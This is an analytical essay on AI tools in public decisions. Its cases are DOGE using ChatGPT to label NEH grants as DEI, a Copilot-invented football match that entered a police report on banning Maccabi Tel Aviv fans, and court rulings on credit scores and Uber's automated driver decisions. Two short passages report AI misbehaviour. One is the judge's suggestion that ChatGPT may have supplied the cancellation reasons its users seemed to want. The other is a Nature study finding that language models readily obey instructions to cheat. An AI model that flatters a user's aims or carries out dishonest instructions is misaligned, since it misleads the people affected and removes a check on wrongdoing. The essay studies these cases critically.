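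An NEH chair was therefore mostly approving other people's judgments long before ChatGPT. But the chair knew whose judgments they were, and those people worked from criteria set by law. For example, NEH is supposed to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including the culture of minority and tribal communities.

NEH very rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Wolfson could recall only a couple of cases from his roughly two decades there, and those involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

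### From the executive orders to the letters

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. A second order that day did the same for "gender ideology", which it defined. In February a third order gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants and cancel some where appropriate. They had to consult the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body in the president's Executive Office charged with cutting spending.

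NEH staff began by rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable", depending on how closely it seemed to relate to the subjects in the orders. The ratings didn't cancel any grants by themselves.

On 12 March two members of DOGE's Small Agencies Team, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the descriptions of NEH grants for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later agreed that these labels were subjective. The same day, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unspent.

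NEH handed over its staff ratings the next day. Fox then looked for reasons to cancel the grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

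ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's proposed "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, because it "focuses on veterans".

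Fox pasted the answers into spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff ratings to make the lists that went to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 31 March Fox told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald.

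McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside NEH's system. McDonald let DOGE use his name without approving the individual cancellations, whereas some automated decisions at least get a human approval that takes a few seconds. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

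### Who could decide and who did

The lawsuit was partly about who had the right to cancel grants. The statute gives the chairperson authority over NEH's grants. Under the executive orders, agency heads were to act and DOGE was to advise them. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McMahon therefore held that DOGE had no power to cancel NEH grants. She also thought the statute didn't allow anyone, including the chairperson, to cancel grants wholesale because a new administration disliked their subjects.

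McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon didn't accept this, partly because of his own email and partly because he couldn't explain the results. For example, he didn't know why DOGE had kept a project to add entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling others that related to inclusiveness. She concluded that someone who can't say why one grant was kept and another cancelled isn't exercising meaningful authority. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, McDonald had formal authority and DOGE had real authority.

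McMahon's reasoning about McDonald also poses a problem for Fox and Cavanaugh. They controlled the outcome, but they could hardly have explained why the whaling museum counted as DEI except by pointing to what ChatGPT had written. She remarks that they admitted they didn't understand their own method. They clearly decided which grants to cancel in the sense that nobody could stop them, but that doesn't settle where their standard came from.

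### Where the standard came from

In fact several standards were in use at once.

| Standard | Who chose it | How it reached each grant |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the subjects in the executive orders | The president, through the orders | NEH staff rated the grant |
| Words such as "tribal" or "gay" in the description | Fox | A keyword search |
| Any relation to DEI | Fox, who left "DEI" undefined | ChatGPT answered yes or no |
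| An award made under President Biden | NEH and DOGE | The date of the award |

Fox set part of the third standard himself. The words "at all" made it very easy for a grant to fail. He also decided that a short description was enough evidence and that a yes was grounds for cancellation. But he left ChatGPT to decide what DEI means, which determines whether restoring a Dutch colonial house has anything to do with it.

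If he had defined a DEI project as one whose main purpose is to change who gets hired or admitted somewhere, comparing a thousand descriptions with that definition would have taken mostly effort and little judgment. Some cases would still have been borderline, but anyone could have checked the answers against the definition. Without a definition, the meaning of DEI could change from one grant to the next, and the two veterans' projects suggest that it did.

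ChatGPT didn't save much effort here, because NEH staff had already reviewed these grants and rated them "not applicable". Fox used ChatGPT to get a different answer. The staff ratings weren't an ideal benchmark, since McDonald testified that they were also meant to find grants that might be cancelled. But they came from people who worked with NEH grants, and Fox could have asked those people what they meant by a "medium" rating.

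Leaving a term undefined transfers judgment to whoever applies it, because they have to decide what it means. This is often sensible. Congress once told the head of a sister agency, the National Endowment for the Arts, to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants, and in 1998 the Supreme Court declined to strike the rule down. Nobody can define decency for every painting in advance, but Congress knew it was giving that judgment to an official and could ask her what she took the word to mean.

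Fox could find out how ChatGPT was applying the term "DEI" only by reading its answers critically, and there is no sign that he did. Reading twenty of the "yes" answers that way would probably have shown him the problem.

McMahon suggests another explanation for the odd answers. ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible, but she had no direct evidence for it, and the wording of the question alone explains much of the oddness. If any connection counts, most projects about people or culture have something to do with diversity. A conscientious student given the same question, the same short descriptions and a twenty-word limit might have given answers nearly as silly.

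### The government's "chosen instrument"

The government argued that there was no constitutional problem because any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not the government's. Fox similarly called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to the excuses of lawyers who file briefs with citations that ChatGPT invented.

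She answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE picked the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. Neither Fox nor the government could name any grant that Fox had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it.

This seems clearly right as an account of responsibility. If the government could avoid responsibility by blaming the software, any agency could get around the constitution by using it. But the ruling doesn't imply that someone at DOGE exercised judgment on each grant. McMahon held the government responsible even though she found that nobody had.

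The lack of individual judgment helped the plaintiffs argue for a class action. American courts allow one only if the members' claims share questions that a court can answer for all of them together. The government said the court would have to examine each grant separately to see whether it was really about DEI. McMahon replied that it hadn't mattered whether the label was correct, because any grant with the label was marked for cancellation. She contrasted this with a case against Walmart, in which the Supreme Court had refused a class action because local supervisors used their own discretion in employment decisions. If Fox had weighed every grant on its merits, the government would have had a better argument against a single ruling for all of them.

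McMahon writes that DOGE "defined the operative viewpoint-based criterion", although she had earlier found that Fox never defined DEI. These statements don't conflict for her purposes, because the government may not punish people for a viewpoint it believes they hold, even if that belief is mistaken. It was enough that DOGE set out to cancel grants it associated with DEI, whatever it took the word to mean. Authorship of a decision requires more, because an organisation that can't say what its criterion covers can't tell when someone has misapplied it.

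### Criteria, reasons and responsiveness

The NEH fails all three tests of authorship, each in a different way. It fails the test on criteria because the people who chose the standard had no authority to do so and did not define its most important word.

One version of the letter told grantees that their grants no longer served NEH's needs and priorities, materially failed to comply with their terms, and stood in the way of redirecting money toward the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI or anything specific to the project. One cancelled project would have produced a complete edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome. ChatGPT had marked it as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". The scholars could not have learned this from such a letter, and would have had trouble replying to it.

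At first, the court couldn't have learned this either. The government initially produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned keywords or ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more. In 2025, before seeing them, she had ruled that the plaintiffs hadn't shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE acted without authority. They won that claim in 2026, largely because the new evidence showed who had made the decisions.

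On responsiveness, McDonald saw that some of the rationales didn't support cancellation and said so, but he couldn't change the outcome. Fox and Cavanaugh could have, but they didn't check. This failure differs from automation bias, since McDonald wasn't fooled. It suggests that asking a person to review an AI system's output achieves little if somebody else can ignore the review.

The written rationales were useful in one respect, because McDonald could see what was wrong with some of them. He would have learned almost nothing from a column of "yes" answers alone.

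Fox defended some of the classifications when lawyers questioned him later. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre of Black Americans after the Civil War. He agreed with ChatGPT that this was DEI, because it was "focused on a singular race". He might well have marked that grant himself if he had read the description carefully in March 2025. But endorsing an answer under questioning is different from having considered it at the time, much as Walton distinguishes defending a standard from having set it. We also can't infer much from this endorsement about how he would have judged the whaling museum.

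A better prompt would not have made the cancellations lawful. If Fox had defined DEI precisely, read every application and signed his own name, the government would have been much closer to making the decision itself. But it would still have been punishing people for their viewpoints, and DOGE would still have had no right to decide.

### What ChatGPT changed

It is hard to know which grants would have survived without ChatGPT. McMahon finds that the government cancelled 1,057 grants because of the DEI label "and that basis alone". DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, so roughly 400 of them did not have the label. She concludes that the government cancelled those because the previous administration had awarded them.

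A "no" from ChatGPT therefore did little to protect a grant. McDonald said the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and only about 40 of roughly 1,500 grants survived. Many of the projects that got a "yes" might have been cancelled anyway, with a different reason recorded.

ChatGPT's answer could have mattered more for projects that had some chance of surviving. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT would have kept an otherwise acceptable archive off that list. McMahon doesn't distinguish the grants that only ChatGPT labelled as DEI from those that NEH staff or Fox's keywords would have caught anyway. Someone with the spreadsheets could estimate how many grants only ChatGPT labelled, but not how Fox and Cavanaugh would have treated those grants if they had never asked ChatGPT.

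The ruling's status on appeal is also uncertain. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records an appeal by one of the scholarly societies in August 2025, but that appeal challenged an earlier order dismissing some of the claims. A higher court could overturn the 2026 ruling without deciding anything about ChatGPT, because the government also argued that the case belonged in a different court that hears contract claims against the United States. Even if the ruling stands, it requires the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but not to pay the grants immediately.

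### Delegating by rule, example or goal

Fox may have asked a one-line question simply because it was the quickest thing to type. But people can also leave instructions vague so that they can ask for something they wouldn't want to spell out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a set of experiments published in *Nature*.

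In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it. Higher reports earned them more money, so somebody who rolled a two could gain by claiming a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them, and the experiments varied how participants instructed the machine.

One group wrote rules stating what the machine should report for each number on the die. Another group chose the machine's training data, which could show honest reporting or different amounts of cheating. A third group set a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, and didn't have to say how the machine should reach that goal.

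About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules and around half of those who chose examples. Only 12–16% of those who set a goal asked for full honesty. Participants were more willing to cheat through examples and goals whether delegation was required or optional.

Someone writing a rule has to state that a two should be reported as a six, which is hard to describe as anything but lying. Turning a dial toward profit leads to the same false reports, but the participant never has to write one down. The dial also makes it easy to choose a middle setting and ask for a little cheating, so the low figure doesn't mean that everyone else wanted the machine to lie every time.

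In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either people or large language models. They didn't always ask models to cheat more often than they asked people, but the models were much more likely to obey instructions to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An organisation that replaces staff with software may therefore lose people who would have refused such instructions.

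These results are only partly relevant to a question like Fox's. In the die game, everyone knows that an honest report is the number on the die. The dial leaves the method unspecified but doesn't change that standard. Fox's question didn't specify what counted as DEI, so there was no known correct answer that could show ChatGPT had misunderstood the term. The experiments are about people avoiding responsibility for something they know to be wrong, which can happen even when the machine's task is clear.

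They don't reveal Fox's motives either. He had typed words like "gay" and "tribal" into a list of search terms he called "Detection Codes", so he seems to have been willing to be explicit. Haste is a better explanation. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees couldn't stall.

The experiments give organisations a reason to make people write down their criteria before handing a task to AI. Some users may drop a request once they have to put it into words. A written definition might not have embarrassed Fox into dropping his request, but it would have given McDonald a better standard than his own sense of the word for checking the rationales.

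## A police report that cited a football match never played

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had advised against admitting them. In a report defending that advice, the force cited an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented it. Unlike at the NEH, where ChatGPT applied a criterion that nobody had defined, people in Birmingham set the criterion, public safety, and the AI supplied a factual premise.

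### The decision to exclude the fans

Birmingham City Council was ultimately responsible, because it issues the event's safety certificate. It takes advice from a Safety Advisory Group, in which the police and other local bodies discuss the risks. Within the police, a "gold" commander sets the strategy for an operation and a "silver" commander turns it into tactics.

The police had grounds for concern. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs, they received intelligence in early September of a call among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. Fans of Legia Warsaw had also caused serious disorder in 2023. But the force at first planned to admit the Maccabi supporters. It changed its mind after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders. They had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November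 2024, when both Maccabi fans and local people committed violence.

Sir Andy Cooke, the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, reconstructed what happened next from about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the meetings. He set out his account in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary dated 14 January (Cooke, 2026). Officers briefed the group orally on 7 October and again on 16 October. At the second meeting the group decided that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets, and its chair told Aston Villa the same day.

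After strong public criticism, the chair asked the police to set out their information in writing, and said the group would rely on it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander prepared the report for a meeting on 24 October. It cited the West Ham match, so that reference reached the group eight days after the decision.

### From a search to Parliament

The claim about the match had been circulating inside the force for longer than that. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who took command of the operation on 17 October, told MPs on 6 January that senior commanders had heard about the match at their first meeting (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The earliest such meeting that Cooke reviewed was on 17 September.

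Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the same hearing that an officer had looked for Maccabi's previous visits in a national football policing database, found nothing and searched online. Guildford was wrong about which search tool the officer had used, but Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, confirmed that the database held nothing. Roberts said Maccabi had played in Britain but nobody had recorded any incidents. The empty result was therefore mild evidence in the fans' favour.

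Copilot replaced it with a match and gave a competition and a date, 9 November 2023. West Ham did play that day, but against the Greek club Olympiacos, as Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, points out in the transcript of a UK Parliament hearing on 1 December. Nobody looked up West Ham's results, which would have exposed the error, and it passed from the search to the commanders and then into a report that, according to Cooke, the most senior level of the force had approved. Someone leaked the report, and in November *The Sunday Times* questioned its accuracy.

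Guildford then gave three explanations in six weeks. On 1 December he told MPs that the West Ham reference was "completely wrong" and had come from "social media scraping". When an MP suggested that it came from an AI search, he replied, "not at all". Later that month The Jewish Chronicle reported accusations that the force had used AI. On 6 January Guildford told the committee, "We do not use AI", and blamed one person's Google search. He wrote to correct this on 12 January, saying he had learned "on Friday afternoon" that the reference came from Copilot (quoted in PC Gamer). He also wrote that his earlier belief was "honestly held" (quoted in The Spectator Australia).

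The Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot before the January hearing, and concluded that he hadn't misled it intentionally. But other people in the force knew by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which may help explain why the news took so long to reach him, since staff have a reason not to mention a tool they aren't supposed to use.

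### Whether AI caused the ban

Cooke's chronology doesn't support press accounts that the ban was based on AI errors. PC Gamer's headline described it as a decision "based on AI making stuff up", and UnHerd (2026) asked why the force had relied on AI for something so contentious. Cooke was satisfied that the silver commander's briefing on 7 October wasn't materially inaccurate, apart from another officer's remark about how many Palestinian flags had been burned at the Ajax match. The briefing on 16 October, when the group made its decision, contained neither the West Ham match nor the other errors he found in the police's written documents.

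The invented match was also a poor argument for a ban. The passage that Mann read to MPs mentioned no trouble at the match, so anyone who believed the passage would have thought that Maccabi had played in London two years earlier, apparently without incident. If anything, that would have been a reason to let the fans in.

It could still have had some influence. Cooke writes that the inaccuracies "would of course have been in the gold and silver commanders' minds" when they recommended the ban. O'Hara's evidence suggests that the West Ham match in particular didn't influence them, because the force was still planning to admit the fans when its commanders first heard about it. But O'Hara wasn't in command at the time, and in the same answer he assured MPs that AI had played no part.

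Maccabi had played at Chelsea, with about 3,000 of their own supporters present, and at Stoke. Mann expected the police in both places to have reports, but Guildford confirmed that his force had asked neither. The invented West Ham match probably did not discourage officers from looking into these real ones, because an officer who took it seriously would presumably have rung the Metropolitan Police to ask how it went and found out that it never happened.

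The nonexistent match could most clearly have mattered on 24 October, when the group looked at the decision again. Even then, it was a small part of an eight- or nine-page report with more damaging errors. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke's inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match, and an interviewee said that it came from Copilot |
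| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over a number of days | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted some individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre, where most Muslim neighbourhoods are |
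| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police mentioned one flag, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and attacks on other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
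| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke traces only the first of these to AI, but the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query. It says some of these were in a letter that the gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The letter said that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was "targeted towards Muslim communities". The committee doesn't identify which claims came from Copilot, and Guildford attributed very similar claims to the Dutch police.

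AI may therefore have contributed to the ban, but through the claims about Amsterdam rather than the match that made the headlines. It probably wasn't decisive, because the police had already told the group on 7 October that they would prefer to have no away fans. Both inquiries connect that change of mind with what the force understood from the Dutch police. AI's role would look larger if the Copilot query about Amsterdam turned out to have come before that change.

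### Confirmation bias or automation bias

Cooke's explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and believe evidence for what one already thinks. Unlike automation bias, it would lead an officer to trust a statement because it fitted his view, whether or not a machine had produced it. Automation bias is also plausible here, since experiments show that people accept wrong answers from AI.

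But the last seven errors in the table all make the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than it was. Simple carelessness would probably have produced some mistakes in the fans' favour. The canal incident is the most telling, because the police had assessed the official Dutch reports that the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, but wrote down something close to the reverse. The force also gave itself little chance to hear objections by asking no foreign police except the Dutch about Maccabi's fans and consulting local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban.

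The West Ham match fits this explanation badly, because it didn't help the case against the fans. A failure to check explains it better. The person who searched may have trusted Copilot, which would be automation bias, or may have thought the date of an old match was too dull to check.

The two biases can also reinforce each other. An officer who asks a chatbot for examples of violence by Maccabi fans will probably get them, and if he trusts the tool, he may mistake his own assumption for independent evidence. It is unclear whether this happened with the claims about Amsterdam.

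The distinction affects what the police should change. A rule that staff must label and check AI output would have caught the West Ham match, but perhaps few of the other errors. An officer assigned to argue for admitting the fans could have found several of those errors by checking the Dutch reports. Cooke thinks the force should have challenged its own recommendation more.

Cooke's diagnosis of confirmation bias is an inspector's judgment, and he calls his views preliminary. Confirmation bias is hard to tell from advocacy, in which people know their evidence is thin and make it look stronger anyway. Mann thought the police had wanted a solution and fitted the evidence to it. Cooke found no sign of malign intent or antisemitism in the evidence about individual officers. The committee saw no evidence of a conspiracy, but it couldn't rule out political pressure, partly because councillors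 who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group.

### Uncertainty absorption

*Organizations* (1958), by James March and Herbert Simon, describes uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone in an organisation draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The people who receive it can't easily judge whether it is right, so they have to go by how much they trust the sender. No large organisation could manage without this, because a chief constable can't read every intelligence log, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever draws the conclusion.

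The figure of 5,000 Dutch officers shows how this can happen without AI. Guildford told MPs that it was a "professional assumption" by the silver commander, who believed that the Dutch had used 2,000 riot police on the day of the match and estimated what three or four days would require. The report stated that the police response "saw 5,000 officers deployed", so the group couldn't have known that the figure was an estimate. The Dutch commanders, however, told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with an Israeli match in Paris.

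The call with the Dutch police followed the same pattern. Nobody recorded it. The chief inspector who took part made notes by hand, sent an email based on them eight days later, and disposed of the notes. His account went up to the silver commander, the gold commander and eventually the chief constable. When MPs asked Guildford why he still believed claims that the Dutch police denied, he said he had no reason to doubt the chief inspector's integrity. That was reasonable, but an honest officer can still misunderstand a call, and Guildford had no recording or notes to check the account against.

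A request for clarity can make matters worse. According to minutes that West Midlands Police (2026) quoted in a letter to the committee, an officer at the 7 October meeting gave his professional judgment "in absence of intelligence". The chief inspector told MPs that "intelligence" means information that somebody has assessed, so the phrase may have meant only that nobody had yet assessed the Dutch account. Even so, that doubt was worth passing on. Two days after the meeting, the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the gold commander replied with the inaccurate letter of 10 October. In the committee's view, the group gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence, to the extent that false claims were made".

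AI changes the first step of this process. Normally the person at the bottom of the chain has seen the evidence and knows how good it is, even if nobody further up does. Cooke's inspectors could interview the Dutch commanders and compare their account with the report. Nobody at West Midlands Police had seen evidence for the West Ham match, because there wasn't any, so nobody had doubts to remember or pass on. The sentence also gave an exact date and named a competition, which in a colleague's note would usually mean that the colleague had looked the match up.

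The sentence appeared in a briefing without a label, so it looked the same as everything the force had checked. This made it easier for Guildford to attribute it first to social media and then to Google. A note saying "from Copilot, not checked" would have taken a few seconds to write and might have prompted somebody to check. However, AI searches can leave better records than people do. The committee saw evidence that linked some of the claims to a Copilot query, but nobody can now recover the chief inspector's notes.

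### Responsibility for the ban

Simon Foster, the region's police and crime commissioner, told the committee that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". He was formally right, but the committee found that the police were its main driver. Cooke thought the force had argued so emphatically that the group had "little or no option" but to agree. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the police had real authority without formal authority. The committee also blamed the group, which had accepted the recommendation on very little evidence although the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

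The ban does reasonably well on the test of criteria, because people with the right to decide chose to put public safety first. It does badly on the test of reasons. The group had considered several risks on 16 October, including protests, but a police press release that day left out the likelihood of wider protest and the danger to the Maccabi fans themselves. The silver commander later told officers that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans". The result on responsiveness is mixed, because the group's chair twice asked the police for better reasons, but the group didn't notice that the reasons it got were partly false. The ban would probably have done about as well on all three tests without Copilot.

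Guildford retired in January 2026, after the home secretary had said that she no longer had confidence in him. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) began an investigation the same month, and on 26 August it announced that it had notified five people that they were under investigation. It is investigating Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two more senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The IOPC says Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the 24 October report, which it describes as having "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That description conflicts with Cooke's chronology, unless it refers to the decision to keep the ban in place. The notices are not findings of guilt, and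 the IOPC says that disciplinary proceedings will not necessarily follow.

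## Credit scores and insurance denials: when a human approval does not count

When critics attacked the Birmingham ban, the police could say that the advisory group had made the decision, and the group could say that it had relied on the police. Credit agencies and lenders can shift responsibility to each other in the same way. An agency supplies scores but lends no money, and a lender turns people down without knowing how the agency calculated their scores. The EU's highest court has ruled on which of them decides. Other courts have considered the closely related question of whether an employee who approves a system's proposal has made a decision.

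### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private company that tells German lenders how likely people are to pay what they owe. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as others in the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. As Nathan Genicot recounts in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the company told her that her score was 85.96% and described its methods in general terms. It refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

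OQ complained to the regional data protection authority, which sided with SCHUFA. OQ then went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

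In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. To assess the effect on the applicant, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse loan applicants with low scores "in almost all cases".

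The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. Under the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the court had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, OQ couldn't have demanded this from SCHUFA. She could have asked the bank, but banks generally don't have the information.

The court didn't settle whether the bank had also made a decision. A lender with the 0.9 threshold discussed earlier would have turned OQ down. It might have had good reasons for that threshold, but it couldn't have told her why she scored below it. SCHUFA could have explained her score but may not have known the bank's threshold. The refusal depended on both the score and the threshold, and possibly nobody at either company knew the reasons for both.

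The CJEU also did not ban credit scoring. German law allows companies to use scores under certain conditions, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this law covered producing them or complied with the GDPR. The CJEU left both questions for that court to decide.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank relies on it alone, and only a piece of information when another bank considers other factors too. This is awkward because an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data. At that stage it may not know how the score will be used, or whether the user will be a bank, an employer or an insurer.

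It is also hard to measure how strongly a lender relies on a score, and the refusal rate that the CJEU cited doesn't measure this. Suppose that two banks each refuse 95% of applicants with low scores. The first bank also refuses 90% of applicants who have similar incomes and debts but adequate scores, so a low score raises the chance of refusal by only five percentage points. The second bank refuses 15% of such applicants, so a low score raises the chance by 80 points. Only the second bank relies heavily on the score, although both refuse low scorers equally often. A regulator could tell the banks apart by looking at their files, or by having each bank reassess some old applications with only the score changed. The credit agency can't do either, although its own legal duties depend on how strongly the lender relies on its score.

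Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, however the buyer uses it. He mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose people's scores, and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of who uses the scores. Genicot's approach would be much easier to apply, and OQ would probably have got her answer sooner. The drawback is conceptual, because a score that no lender ever looked at would also count as a decision, but this is unlikely to bother people who want to know why their score is low.

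The argument about a gap in protection depends on one company producing the score and another using it. A bank that builds its own score can explain it, so there is less reason to treat the score as a separate decision from what the bank's staff do with it. Whether the staff's approval counts then depends on how much they do.

### Uber's fraud team

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the court that software only flagged suspicious activity and that a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber said two team members had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted that this was meaningful human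 intervention.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber said its Krakow risk team had investigated every case by hand, but the judges held that it hadn't shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and based its decision on that conversation.

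Both courts considered the same procedure, but the lower court relied on Uber's description of it, while the appeal court wanted evidence that it worked as described. Two signatures don't provide that evidence, because the paperwork would look the same whether the reviewers worked independently or simply followed the software. If they work independently and each has an even chance of spotting a false alarm, a quarter of false alarms will get past both, but if they both follow the software, all of them will.

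The appeal rulings covered more than closed accounts. TaxiPoint reported that one case involved four drivers whom Uber had dismissed through the app, while six other Uber drivers and three Ola drivers were seeking data about themselves. According to an account reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the processes that met the legal definition of automated decisions included assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating the probability of fraud. Although small matters for a single trip, these decisions determine much of what a driver earns over a year.

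In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to follow the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, calls the rulings a partial victory for drivers. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) notes that the companies had to disclose which factors counted and roughly how much weight each had, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The judges accepted that the companies had trade secrets, but not that these justified withholding everything.

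Metikoš objects that the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted someone an explanation of a decision that wasn't fully automated, and Metikoš prefers that approach. He thinks the people affected need an explanation just as much when a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it.

The narrow reading also gives companies an incentive to add a human reviewer, because doing so lets them avoid the duty to explain their algorithm if a court considers the review meaningful. The review might be useful, but a driver who wants to argue that it was only symbolic needs to know how the decision was made, and may have no right to find out without first winning that argument. The Court of Appeal reduced this problem by expecting Uber to prove that its reviews were real. Eight months later, the SCHUFA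 judgment reduced it in a different way for scores that one company sells to another.

### The fine for automatic suspensions

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL. The case concerned events from 2018 to 2022.

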